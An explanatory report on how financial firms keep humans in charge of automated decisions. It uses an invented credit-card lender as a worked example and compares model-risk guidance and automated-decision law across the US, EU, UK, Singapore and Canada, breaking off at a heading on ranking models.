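# Board committees, audit trails and model governance as tools for human oversight of automated decisions in finance

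## Automated decisions in finance and the three tools for overseeing them

Banks, insurers and lenders leave many routine decisions to software. An automated decision is one about a person or a transaction that software makes wholly or largely by itself, such as whether to issue a credit card, whether to block a payment as suspected fraud, what to charge for car insurance, or whether to pay a claim. These decisions usually rely on a model, a quantitative method that turns input data into an estimate, such as the probability that a borrower will default. Some models are short formulas that a clerk could work through by hand. Others come from machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past cases, and even their developers may struggle to explain a particular result.

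A model that misreads a payslip repeats the error for every similar applicant until somebody stops it, whereas a clerk who makes the same mistake harms one applicant. Supervisors call this danger model risk, meaning the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or used wrongly, and they have issued guidance on managing it.

Firms have three main tools for keeping people in charge of automated decisions. A model governance framework is the set of policies, roles and controls that cover a model from proposal to retirement. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of the inputs, model versions, outputs and human actions behind a decision. An AI ethics committee is a standing body, at board level or reporting to the board, that reviews uses of AI against ethical and conduct standards. A lender can have all three and still reject creditworthy applicants for months without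 anyone noticing, so the limits of each tool matter.

### What firms automate today

*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from the Financial Stability Board, gives a broad recent overview of the uses of AI in finance. The Board is the international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The final version, published on 15 October 2026, sets out 12 voluntary practices and, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), adds material to the draft on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers.

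According to the draft, banks use AI widely in credit risk, fraud detection, document processing and internal controls. They are more cautious about using it for core decisions in customer-facing business, partly because the results are hard to explain. Credit cards and car loans are an exception, with several banks using models to approve or decline requests for new credit or higher limits. These models often draw on payment behaviour or cash flow that a conventional credit file leaves out. Insurers are replacing or supplementing older rule-based systems with AI in underwriting, claims handling and fraud detection. Payment firms rely on AI to check new customers' identities and screen transactions as they happen.

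Some software, such as the card models, automates the decision itself, while other software only prepares material for the people who decide. At one large insurer that the Financial Stability Board describes, staff send the underwriting team about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary assessment of a client. The team used to take one to three days to produce each assessment. Software now drafts it in about 45 seconds, and the underwriters review the draft.

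A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, two UK regulators, gives a rough idea of scale. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 responding firms used AI. Of the 105 that answered the detailed questions, 80% had deployed AI agents (systems that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal), mostly to support human decisions. About 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents to approve customer outcomes, start payments or execute trades, or planned to in the coming year.

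That 9% does not capture all automated decision-making, since a credit-scoring model that declines thousands of people a day need not be an agent. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* gives more relevant figures from the regulators' 2024 survey, in which 55% of AI use cases involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. The 2% from 2024 is a share of use cases, whereas the 2% from 2026 is a share of firms, so comparing them does not show whether autonomy has grown.

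### One application at an invented lender

Northmere is an invented lender that receives 10,000 credit card applications a day. All its figures are invented too. One evening a woman applies on her phone.

She enters her income, rent and employer. Northmere's software fetches her credit file from a credit bureau and, with her consent, a year of transactions from her bank. It converts these data into the model's inputs, such as the ratio of her debts to her income. The model then computes a 4.6% probability that she will default within a year, which serves as her score.

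The score decides nothing until somebody sets a cut-off. Suppose that Northmere earns £100 on a customer who repays and loses £1,900 on one who defaults. If *p* is the probability of default, lending pays on average when

(1 − *p*) × 100 > *p* × 1,900,

which holds when *p* is below 100 / 2,000, or 5%. Managers therefore put the cut-off at 5%. They could choose a stricter one to be safe, or a looser one to win market share. That choice belongs to people, and a dispute about a refusal may really be a dispute about the cut-off and have little to do with the model.

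The estimate is too rough to trust close to the line, so Northmere refers applicants who score between 4% and 6% to its staff, along with a few whose data conflict. On a typical day the software approves 6,000 applications, declines 3,200 and refers 800. The woman scored 4.6%, so her application goes to an underwriter with a recommendation to approve. The underwriter can accept the recommendation or override it. Northmere then tells her the result. If it had refused her, it would also have given its main reasons and a way to ask for a review.

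The referral band is narrow because human review is expensive. At 15 minutes each, 800 referrals a day take 200 hours, the work of about 27 underwriters. Reviewing all 10,000 applications would take about 333 underwriters. So no person at Northmere looks at 92% of applications before the customer has an answer. The lender uses a human-in-the-loop arrangement, in which a person approves each decision before it takes effect, only for doubtful cases. Reviewing every decision becomes harder as software acts faster. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, judged that a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent is unlikely to be realistic.

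### Where each tool acts

Most of the governance framework's work was done before the woman applied. Months earlier, the cards team had proposed the model and entered it in the model inventory, the firm's list of its models with their purpose, owner, risk rating and status. Colleagues who had no part in building it tested it on past applicants, a step called validation. A named manager then approved it for credit cards only. The framework still operates after approval, because the model loses accuracy as conditions move away from those in the data used to develop it, a process known as drift. But it oversees the model as a whole and does not review individual applications such as hers.

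The audit trail begins when she presses the button. Northmere's system stores her inputs at that moment, the model version, the score of 4.6%, the cut-off then in force and the referral. Later it adds the underwriter's name, decision and reason. Model documentation is separate from the audit trail, though the two are easily confused. The Financial Stability Board suggests that firms document each AI use case with its purpose, data sources, assumptions, limitations, accountable staff and test findings. A lender could have all of this documentation and still be unable to explain why it refused a particular customer.

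The committee sits above both and decides what Northmere may do with models. It might allow the use of bank transactions to estimate income but forbid any inference about health from payments to a pharmacy. It might also require a person to confirm every refusal of an existing customer. Similarly, under the draft practices, boards can set limits on AI as part of the firm's risk appetite and prohibit some uses, such as fully automated decision-making in critical business areas. The committee will see reports but never the woman's file, so its control over the models depends on the quality of those reports.

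### The three lines of defence

Financial firms commonly divide the work of using these tools among three lines of defence. At Northmere, the cards business is the first line. It owns the model, profits from it and answers for its results. Risk and compliance staff are the second line. They validate the model, monitor risk across the firm and can object to what the business wants. Internal audit is the third line. It checks whether the first two followed the rules, and it reports to the board.

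The duties are divided because of incentives, since a cards manager with a growth target is badly placed to be the only judge of whether the cut-off is too loose. The Financial Stability Board calls it essential that audit, risk management and testing stay separate from development teams, and adds that the people doing this work need the skill and the power to challenge. The usual term is effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force changes. Separating the teams provides independence but not expertise or standing, and a validator who cannot follow the model, or whose objections the business routinely overrules, adds little beyond a formal sign-off.

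One very large bank in the draft's case studies, however, found that letting each business line develop its own AI had limits, and created a central group that reports to the chief executive. The group chooses which uses come first, coordinates their deployment and ensures that risk and compliance standards apply consistently. This probably makes standards more uniform, but it also makes one person responsible for speeding AI up and for part of the work of holding it back, so independent review has to come from outside the group. In smaller firms the lines are often less formal, and the draft allows for them to vary with a firm's size and complexity.

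### One decision, one model, the whole firm

Suppose the company supplying Northmere with bank data changes its format overnight, and weekly wages arrive labelled "monthly". The software multiplies them by 12 instead of 52, so applicants with weekly pay appear to earn less than a quarter of their actual wages.

An underwriter who handles one of these people as a referral may compare the figure with a payslip, see the mistake and approve the card. This oversight of a single decision helps only that applicant. Most of the others now score so badly that the software declines them without a referral. Catching the fault for all of them requires oversight of the model, which means somebody has to compare refusals across groups of applicants and ask why one group's rate has jumped. If the same data also feed the models that set credit limits and flag fraud, the repair is incomplete until someone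 who can see all the firm's uses of AI identifies every model that relies on the supplier.

The committee could easily miss an error that affects only applicants with weekly pay. Suppose they make up 500 of the 10,000 daily applicants, and the software's refusal rate among them rises from 32% to 62%. The software then refuses 150 more applicants a day, but the overall rate on the committee's summary page rises only from 32% to 33.5%, which looks like ordinary variation. The audit trail accurately records these decisions, including the wrong income figures, but nobody has a reason to open it.

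Descriptions of oversight often omit the level at which people review decisions. A large bank in the Financial Stability Board draft runs an AI agent that spots new fraud patterns and proposes rules for detecting them. The bank calls this process human-in-the-loop because fraud analysts approve every new rule, though they do not approve each payment that a rule stops. This may well be sensible for a bank that handles millions of payments a day, but it does not help a customer whose card is blocked at a shop till and who needs someone who can look at her payment.

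### Four tests

The tools give people real control if a decision can be reconstructed, if someone can notice when it is wrong and change it, and if outcomes improve as a result.

Reconstruction is the most mechanical check. A reviewer picks a refusal from, say, eight months ago and asks staff who did not build the model to show the inputs, the model version, the cut-off and any human step, then to rerun the inputs and get the same score. This may be impossible when the model comes from an outside supplier. The Financial Stability Board warns that suppliers may change the model underneath a product without adequate notice. The lender may then no longer have access to the version that produced the decision.

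To notice an error, a lender has to compare its decision with what happened afterwards, which it can do only for applicants it approved. Northmere finds out if a customer defaults, but not if an applicant it refused would have repaid, because she never had the card. She might spot the mistake herself if she knows what role software played and what it relied on. *An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of a global survey, reports that errors become harder to detect as decision-making becomes more automated. Adding a human reviewer may not solve the problem, because people tend to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny, a tendency known as automation bias. The Financial Stability Board lists the belief that human involvement guarantees effective oversight among the misconceptions that weaken it.

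Someone who notices a mistake must also be able to act on it. A call-centre worker at Northmere may be sure that a refusal was wrong but be unable to reopen it. The underwriter can reopen it, but has 30 files to clear in a day and may have to fill in a form for every override and none for agreement. Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the ability, the authority and the incentive to change the outcome, and the underwriter in this example lacks the incentive. With AI agents, even a willing reviewer may come too late, since some of the agents' actions are difficult or impossible to undo.

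Evidence on outcomes is by far the most limited. Two case studies in the draft practices report results, but neither isolates the effect of human oversight. In the first, a regional bank's models identified over 95% of the small-business loans that went bad in 2022 at least three months ahead, and over 80% of the borrowers it identified as at risk avoided default after the bank stepped in early. Without a similar group of borrowers whom the bank left alone, it is impossible to know how many would have recovered anyway. In the second, the bank with the fraud agent cut its fraud losses by more than 20% in a year, but that figure combines the effects of the agent, the analysts who approve its rules and anything else that changed during that time.

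To find out whether its underwriters make better decisions than its software, Northmere could send them a random half of the applications that score between 4% and 6%, let the software decide the rest, and compare defaults, complaints and successful appeals a year later. Evidence that a policy exists is far easier to get. DIGIT reports that in the 2026 UK survey, 94% of the firms that answered in full had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, while only about half reported ongoing monitoring.

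## Finding out what law and supervisors require

A lender's duties depend on where its customers live, which licence it holds and what it automates. Some duties come from statutes that a refused applicant can enforce, and these mostly cover the customer's right to reasons and to a human reviewer. Others come from guidance, which mostly covers models and boards and describes the practices a supervisor hopes to find at a well-run firm. A bank can therefore satisfy its supervisor's model experts and still break the law in how it refuses loans.

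### US guidance on model risk

US bank supervisors used the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, for 15 years. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it jointly with the Federal Reserve, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new text keeps validation, monitoring and effective challenge but loosens or drops much of the detail.

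| Point | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All that the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to size and model use | Mainly those with over $30 billion in total assets |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that apply theory to turn data into estimates | Only complex methods of this kind; simple arithmetic and fixed rules fall outside |
| What counts as harm | Adverse consequences, including financial loss, poor decisions and damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
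| Board | Keeps model risk within its tolerance | No mention |
| Periodic review | Every model, at least once a year | No set interval |
| Overrides | Banks analyse them and the reasons for them | No mention |
| Model inventory | Banks should keep one | Common industry practice |
| Internal audit | Assesses the whole framework | Assesses it where the bank gives audit this role |
| Generative AI and AI agents | No mention | Outside the scope |

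The board's part changed most. In 2011 the agencies told directors to make sure that model risk stayed within their tolerance. Under the full guidance, reproduced by the FDIC (2024), the board bore ultimate responsibility, senior managers reported to it regularly on significant model risk and compliance with policy, and the board or its delegates approved the policies and reviewed them every year. SR 26-2 omits all of this. It does not mention a board of directors or senior management, and recommends only clear roles with well-defined accountability. Directors still answer for a bank's safety under other law, but a risk officer can no longer cite the guidance to get model risk on the board's agenda, and an examiner can no longer cite it when directors never discuss models.

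The new guidance also omits the passage on overrides. According to the FDIC text, a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improve results, is often a sign that the model needs rebuilding. A bank that follows only the new guidance could stop counting how often its underwriters disagree with the software, and would lose one of its cheaper ways to notice a faulty model.

Under the narrower definition, Northmere's software for estimating the probability of default would count as a model. The rule that declines everyone who scores above 6% probably would not, because it is a fixed rule with no statistical theory behind it, even though it decides the outcome for thousands of applicants a day. The definition also excludes simple spreadsheet calculations, whereas the older text singled out spreadsheets that staff build for themselves as particularly prone to model risk.

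The $30 billion threshold is not strict, because the agencies add that the guidance may also be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models or with activities beyond traditional community banking. An online bank that approves every loan by machine learning could fit that description. Many US consumer lenders are not banks, and for them both texts have only ever been examples they could choose to follow.

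The sentence that has drawn the most attention, "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", changes less than it seems to. In 2021 the agencies had already written into their regulations that examiners would not criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance, and SR 26-2 cites those regulations. Under a footnote, supervisors can also still act against breaches of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore has to show that a bank's practice is dangerous. If a bank has no model inventory, the examiner would need to show, for example, that the bank could not tell which of its models relied on a faulty data feed and that this put the bank at risk.

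The agencies left out generative AI (models that produce text, code or images) and AI agents because they are new and change quickly. Banks are supposed to set controls for these through their own risk management. The guidance still covers other machine learning, so it applies to a credit score but not to a chatbot that interviews the applicant and drafts a recommendation. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including both excluded kinds. It also withdrew the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, the only text in the set specifically about credit scores.

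### US law on refused applicants

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, protect applicants who are refused credit, while this guidance does not. The Act and the regulation bind all creditors, including non-banks, whatever technology they use.

Under Regulation B, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score or that it followed its internal policy. The reasons must also match the factors the lender actually scored. This is hard for a model that combines hundreds of inputs, but the regulation makes no exception for complex models.

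Specific reasons also help expose errors. When Northmere's software reads weekly wages as monthly, an applicant who learns that her income was too low for the credit she requested has reason to send in a payslip. If she learns only that she missed the required score, she doesn't know what to correct.

For consumer credit, Regulation B requires lenders to keep the application and the information they used to evaluate it for 25 months. This is closer to an audit trail than anything in SR 11-7 or SR 26-2, which both concern the documentation of models rather than the record of each decision. But Regulation B does not expressly require lenders to keep the version of the model they used, and without it nobody can rerun the score. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which federal agencies can also enforce, an applicant can sue for her actual losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000,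 but she has no right to have a person reconsider her application.

### The EU's AI Act

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act apply only to uses on a "high-risk" list. The list includes software that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals, and software that assesses risk and sets prices in life and health insurance. It exempts software that detects financial fraud and does not mention car insurance. A bank's model for deciding credit card applications is therefore high-risk, but its model for blocking card payments that look fraudulent is not.

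These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to Leaseurope, the trade federation for European leasing companies. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that took effect a few days before that date, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for credit scoring and the other uses on the list. The legislators said that technical standards and national authorities were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than they expected.

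A system already in service when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Lenders rebuild credit models every few years, so the exemption will lapse, but firms and authorities may well disagree about whether retraining a model on newer data counts as a significant design change.

The Act divides the work between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both. The provider must design the system so that it logs events automatically and so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Financial firms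 keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. If a lender kept its logs only for the minimum period, a reviewer who wants to reconstruct a refusal from eight months ago may find nothing.

Lenders must also assess how a credit-scoring system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it, and tell applicants that they use one. A person significantly harmed by the resulting decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it. Fines for breaching the provider's or deployer's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In most cases the financial supervisor will enforce the rules against banks and insurers.

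The Act gives the board no task. European firms must look for the board's duties in financial law, such as the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has made a firm's management body responsible for its technology risk since January 2025.

Besides moving dates, the omnibus requires firms only to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whereas previously they had to ensure that it was sufficient. It also gives deployers of high-risk systems a narrow permission, previously limited to providers, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity in order to find and correct bias. A bank that buys its scoring model from a supplier can now use such data to do its own bias testing, where that is strictly necessary.

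### Data protection and two rulings on credit scores

European applicants have protection before December 2027. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions made solely by software that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A firm may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting firms rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision, so lenders that depend on this exception need to track the proposal.

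In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed firms' argument that Article 22 did not concern them because a person, or another company, made the final decision. A lender in Germany had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau, supplied a poor score. When she asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

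The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges also pointed out that SCHUFA's reading would leave the applicant without an explanation. The bureau would not owe her one because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how the bureau had calculated the score.

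The ruling concerned a score from an outside bureau. Its reasoning probably extends to a lender whose own underwriters almost always accept the software's recommendation, since their presence makes no difference to the result either. The court did not settle how much a reviewer must do for the review to count as meaningful.

In the second case, C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this duty, because she could not understand either. The court suggested that a firm could explain how far different data would have changed the result. If a firm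 claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to the authority or the court, which then weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

An explanation of this kind would quickly expose Northmere's payroll error. Suppose an applicant earns £600 a week, or £31,200 a year, but the software multiplies her weekly pay by 12 and records £7,200. If the lender tells her that it would have approved an income of £20,000, she can see that it has the wrong figure. To give her that answer, the lender must have stored her inputs and be able to rerun the model with one of them changed. Lenders therefore need such records to comply with the ruling, even though it never mentions an audit trail.

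The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive goes further by giving consumers a right to an explanation and to human review whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing. A lender therefore cannot avoid the duty by showing that an underwriter took part. The directive required member states to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. Breaches of Article 22 of the GDPR can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, and people can also claim compensation.

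### United Kingdom

The UK combines guidance for banks with personal liability for their managers. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, published supervisory statement SS1/23 on model risk in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. The statement covers only UK banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, so it does not apply to many smaller lenders.

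SS1/23 gives the board a role similar to the one the US agencies have now dropped. Directors approve a framework for the whole firm, set the firm's appetite for model risk and receive regular reports. The PRA also expects a named senior manager to take overall responsibility for the framework. A supervisory statement is not a rule, so the PRA cannot fine a bank simply for departing from it. But the PRA can demand that the bank fix problems, commission an outside review at the bank's expense, or act under its binding rules on risk management.

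The senior managers regime applies more widely, to nearly all authorised financial firms, including consumer lenders. When a firm breaks a regulatory requirement, the regulator can act against the manager responsible for that area if it can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. In 2023 the PRA fined the former chief information officer of TSB, a retail bank, £81,620 over how he oversaw a supplier in a computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. No AI was involved, but a manager who signs off a credit model from an outside supplier is in a similar position and has good reason to keep a record of the questions they asked and the answers they received.

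The UK loosened its rules on automated decisions in February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. The Act replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. Firms no longer need to meet one of three exceptions before letting software alone make a significant decision. Instead, they must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, so having somebody click through every case does not exempt a firm from these safeguards. Fines can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

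Northmere can therefore let software decide most of its applications, as long as those safeguards work. Much stricter limits still apply to health, ethnicity and other sensitive data. If Northmere's model inferred a customer's health from pharmacy payments, the lender might need that customer's explicit consent, so its committee has both legal and ethical reasons to forbid the practice.

More change may follow. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat their customers, published its Mills Review of AI in retail finance in summer 2026. According to a summary of the review by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), AI is moving from a back-office tool towards a more autonomous part of regulated services, which raises questions about governance and accountability.

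### Singapore and Canada

The Monetary Authority of Singapore began consulting on its proposed Guidelines on AI Risk Management in November 2025. The proposed text covers all financial institutions and all AI, including the generative models and agents that the US agencies left out. It makes the board and senior managers responsible for governing AI risk, and calls for an inventory of AI uses and for human oversight in proportion to the risk. Firms would have 12 months to adapt once the authority issued the final version. Guidelines in Singapore do not carry their own penalties, but the authority considers a firm's observance of them when assessing its overall risk.

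Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline applies to federally regulated banks, insurers and trust companies. It expressly includes AI and machine learning, and covers every model from design to retirement, with tighter controls for riskier models. A firm that falls short can expect closer supervision, and OSFI can issue formal directions if it finds unsafe practices.

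E-23 gives customers no rights, but since September 2023 Quebec's privacy law has let people in the province who learn of a fully automated decision ask for the reasons and present their case to an employee who can review it.

### The standing of the FSB's 12 practices

DIGIT reports that the final version of the Financial Stability Board's 12 practices for AI describes them as a flexible framework, not as binding international standards. Four cover governance across the firm, and eight cover managing AI throughout its life cycle. They include oversight by senior leadership, records of AI use, and human supervision proportionate to each application's risk, complexity and autonomy.

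The Financial Stability Board noted in its June draft that its decisions create no legal rights or obligations, and that a firm that adopts the draft's 12 practices must still meet local law. A lender therefore cannot defend an unexplained refusal of credit by showing that it followed all of them.

National supervisors may still give the practices some force. The law firm Skadden predicted in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), written about the June draft, that the practices would influence supervision. This seems likely, since the Board's members include the authorities that supervise the largest banks. The practices also fill a gap for US banks for now, because they cover generative AI and agents, which SR 26-2 does not.

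### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Whom it covers, and from when | Board and senior managers | Records | Human review | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: SR 26-2 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets; April 2026 | No mention | Model inventory and documentation, as good practice | No mention of individual decisions | No criticism for non-compliance alone; action for unsafe practices or breaches of law |
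| US: Equal Credit Opportunity Act | All creditors; in force | No duty | Consumer application data for 25 months | No right to it; specific reasons for a refusal | Damages and agency enforcement |
| EU: AI Act | Providers and deployers of credit scoring; 2 December 2027 | No duty | Automatic logs for at least six months | Trained overseers with authority to reverse outputs | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
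| EU: GDPR | Firms that process personal data; May 2018 | No specific duty | Enough to explain a particular result | On request, where software decides alone | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover; compensation |
| UK: SS1/23 | Banks with approved internal capital models; May 2024 | Board approves the framework; a named manager answers for it | Model inventory and documentation | No right for customers | Demands for repairs, outside reviews |
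| UK: senior managers regime | Nearly all authorised firms; in force | Reasonable steps to prevent breaches | Statement of each manager's responsibilities | No duty | Personal fines and bans |
| UK: automated decisions | Firms that process personal data; February 2026 | No specific duty | Enough to inform the person about the decision | On request, where software decides alone | Fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover |
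| Singapore: AI guidelines, as proposed | All financial institutions; 12 months after the final version | Both govern AI risk | Inventory of AI uses | In proportion to risk | A worse supervisory risk assessment |
| Canada: Guideline E-23 | Federally regulated institutions; 1 May 2027 | Clear reporting lines and adequate resources | Model inventory and documentation | No right for customers | Closer supervision; directions for unsafe practices |
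| FSB: 12 practices | Voluntary; October 2026 | Oversight by senior leadership | Records of AI use | In proportion to risk and autonomy | No legal effect |

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the GDPR apply to a ten-line scorecard as much as to an AI system, and SR 26-2 covers statistical models that nobody would call AI. A legal team that reads these rules one at a time can therefore easily go wrong by asking whether a system is AI. It works better for compliance staff to start with a decision, such as one refused application, and list every rule that applied to it on the day it was refused, the person who answers for each rule, and the document that would prove compliance. If two teams give different answers, or if the only proof is a policy, the firm has found a gap. Staff need to repeat the exercise because several of these dates and duties have changed within the past year.

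### Principles or binding rules

In SR 26-2, the US agencies make the usual case for principles over detailed rules. They observe that a similar model can present different risks at two banks. A detailed rule would then be too strict for one bank and too lenient for the other. Principles can also remain useful as technology changes. SR 11-7 lasted for 15 years and could be applied to machine learning because it described what good review achieves without prescribing techniques. The EU, by contrast, wrote detailed duties before the technical standards for them existed, and had to postpone those duties by 16 months.

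But supervisors can withdraw principles as easily as they issue them. The US agencies removed the board's duties with a letter, whereas European legislators had to pass a new regulation just to change a date. Customers also cannot enforce principles. The SCHUFA ruling came about because a refused applicant had a legal right to information and went to court over it.

Incentives are a further reason not to rely on principles alone. A default costs Northmere much more than a mistaken refusal. The lender would want a good credit model even if no supervisor existed, because bad loans show up in its accounts. It has far less reason to look for people it refused by mistake. The definition of model risk in SR 26-2 has the same bias, because it focuses on financial consequences.

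Even binding rights depend on people using them, and most refused applicants try another lender instead. A firm can also satisfy the wording of a rule by having a reviewer who never changes a decision.

Duties towards customers are probably best made binding, above all the duties to give specific reasons, keep the record behind a decision and provide a reviewer who can reverse it. Principles suit validation and monitoring methods, because these vary with the model and the lender's own money is at stake. The board's role fits neither group neatly, because a rule can require directors to receive reports on models but cannot easily make them question those reports. The UK therefore holds a named individual accountable if something goes wrong.

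## Listing the models in use and ranking them by risk

A manager can answer only for the models she knows about, so the model inventory has to come before most other controls. According to the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, an effective inventory holds enough information for a bank to understand the risk of each model and of all its models together. It covers models under development as well as those in use.

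### Finding the models

A firm can start by asking each department which models it runs. This works well for scorecards, because the people who maintain them know they are models, but less well for purchased software. A claims manager who bought a product to route files may not know that it also ranks claims by how suspicious they look. An underwriter who pastes payslips into a public chatbot to save time also has good reason not to report it.

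Northmere therefore also works backwards from its decisions. Compliance staff go through each product, note every point where Northmere accepts, refuses, charges or blocks a customer, and ask what software produced the decision. The technology department traces which programs send data to those points, and the purchasing department goes through its contracts. The Financial Stability Board likewise suggests that firms build on records they already keep, such as registers of systems and outside suppliers.

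Two independent searches also give a rough idea of how many models both have missed. Suppose departments report 80 models and the technology department finds 60, of which 48 are also on the departments' list. The departments have reported 48 of the 60 models that the other search found, or 80%. If they were equally good at reporting the rest, their 80 models are 80% of the total, so the total is about 100. The two searches together found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92, so about eight are still missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. For models the estimate is probably too low, because both searches tend to miss tools that staff keep hidden.

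A register of suppliers can miss models in purchased software because it lists products, and one product may contain several models. A supplier can also add a model in an ordinary update to a product that Northmere has used for years. At purchase and at each renewal, Northmere can ask whether the product scores, ranks or decides anything about a customer, and require the supplier to tell it if the answer changes. SR 26-2 acknowledges that a bank may never see a supplier's code, data or method, but a bank should still understand the model's design and performance and the data used to develop it. If the supplier refuses to explain these, the bank should record the refusal in the inventory too.

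AI tools that staff adopt without approval may leave no contract to find. Some institutions in the Financial Stability Board's case studies restrict staff to specified AI tools on prescribed platforms. This keeps AI use visible as long as the approved tools are good enough for the work. If they are not, staff can use their own phones, which the firm's network logs do not cover. The firm may then find better clues in the work itself, such as an underwriter's written reasons suddenly becoming longer and all sounding alike. Staff will report less chatbot use if the firm punishes everyone who admits to it, so an amnesty during the first search makes sense. SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, so a bank that lists only what the guidance covers would omit a chatbot even after finding it.

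### What an entry records

The Financial Stability Board's draft lists the information firms can record about each use of AI. The table applies that list to Northmere's card approval model.

| Information in the entry | Northmere's card approval model |
|---|---|
| The model and the reason for choosing it | Machine-learning estimate of default within a year; more accurate than the old scorecard |
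| Approved and prohibited uses | New credit cards only; no car loans or limit increases |
| Origin | In-house |
| Materiality, risk and safeguards | High; underwriters decide applications that score between 4% and 6% |
| Business lines, products and customers affected | Credit cards; 10,000 applicants a day |
| Assumptions and limitations | Future borrowers behave like past ones; no repayment data on refused applicants |
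| Data sources | Application form, credit bureau, supplier of bank data |
| Accountable people | Head of cards; the validator who signed off the last test |
| Dependencies | The bank-data feed, which also supplies the credit-limit and fraud models |
| Stage of life | In operation |
| Findings from tests and monitoring | Date of the last check; one repair outstanding |
| Information from suppliers | Notices of changes to the bank data |

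The inventory's line on dependencies would have helped Northmere resolve its problem with weekly wages sooner. Once someone noticed that the supplier had changed its format, a search of the inventory would have shown every other model that took the same feed, which a list of names and owners would not. SR 26-2 treats such dependencies as part of aggregate risk, because models that share data, assumptions or methods can go wrong at the same time.

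Some large international banks keep one central inventory of models in dedicated software, according to the Financial Stability Board's case study. The software can track approvals and open issues automatically, show which models depend on one another, and follow each model through checkpoints at key stages of its life. Some banks that use less AI keep their inventories in spreadsheets. The case study does not report how many models are missing from either kind of inventory.

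A spreadsheet is probably enough for a lender with 20 models and one careful person in charge of the list. But copies soon diverge, and a spreadsheet cannot stop anyone from launching an unlisted model. A central system can block such launches if the technology department refuses to release software that has no inventory number. This check still misses chatbots used in a browser and updates from suppliers, because neither goes through the release process.

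Inventories also become outdated. An entry may name an owner who left the firm last year, or list a model as "in testing" when it has been used to refuse customers for months. Internal auditors can check for this by taking 20 recent decisions and looking up the software behind each one in the inventory. This is a better test than picking 20 entries and confirming that those models exist, which can't reveal models missing from the inventory.

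### Ranking three models

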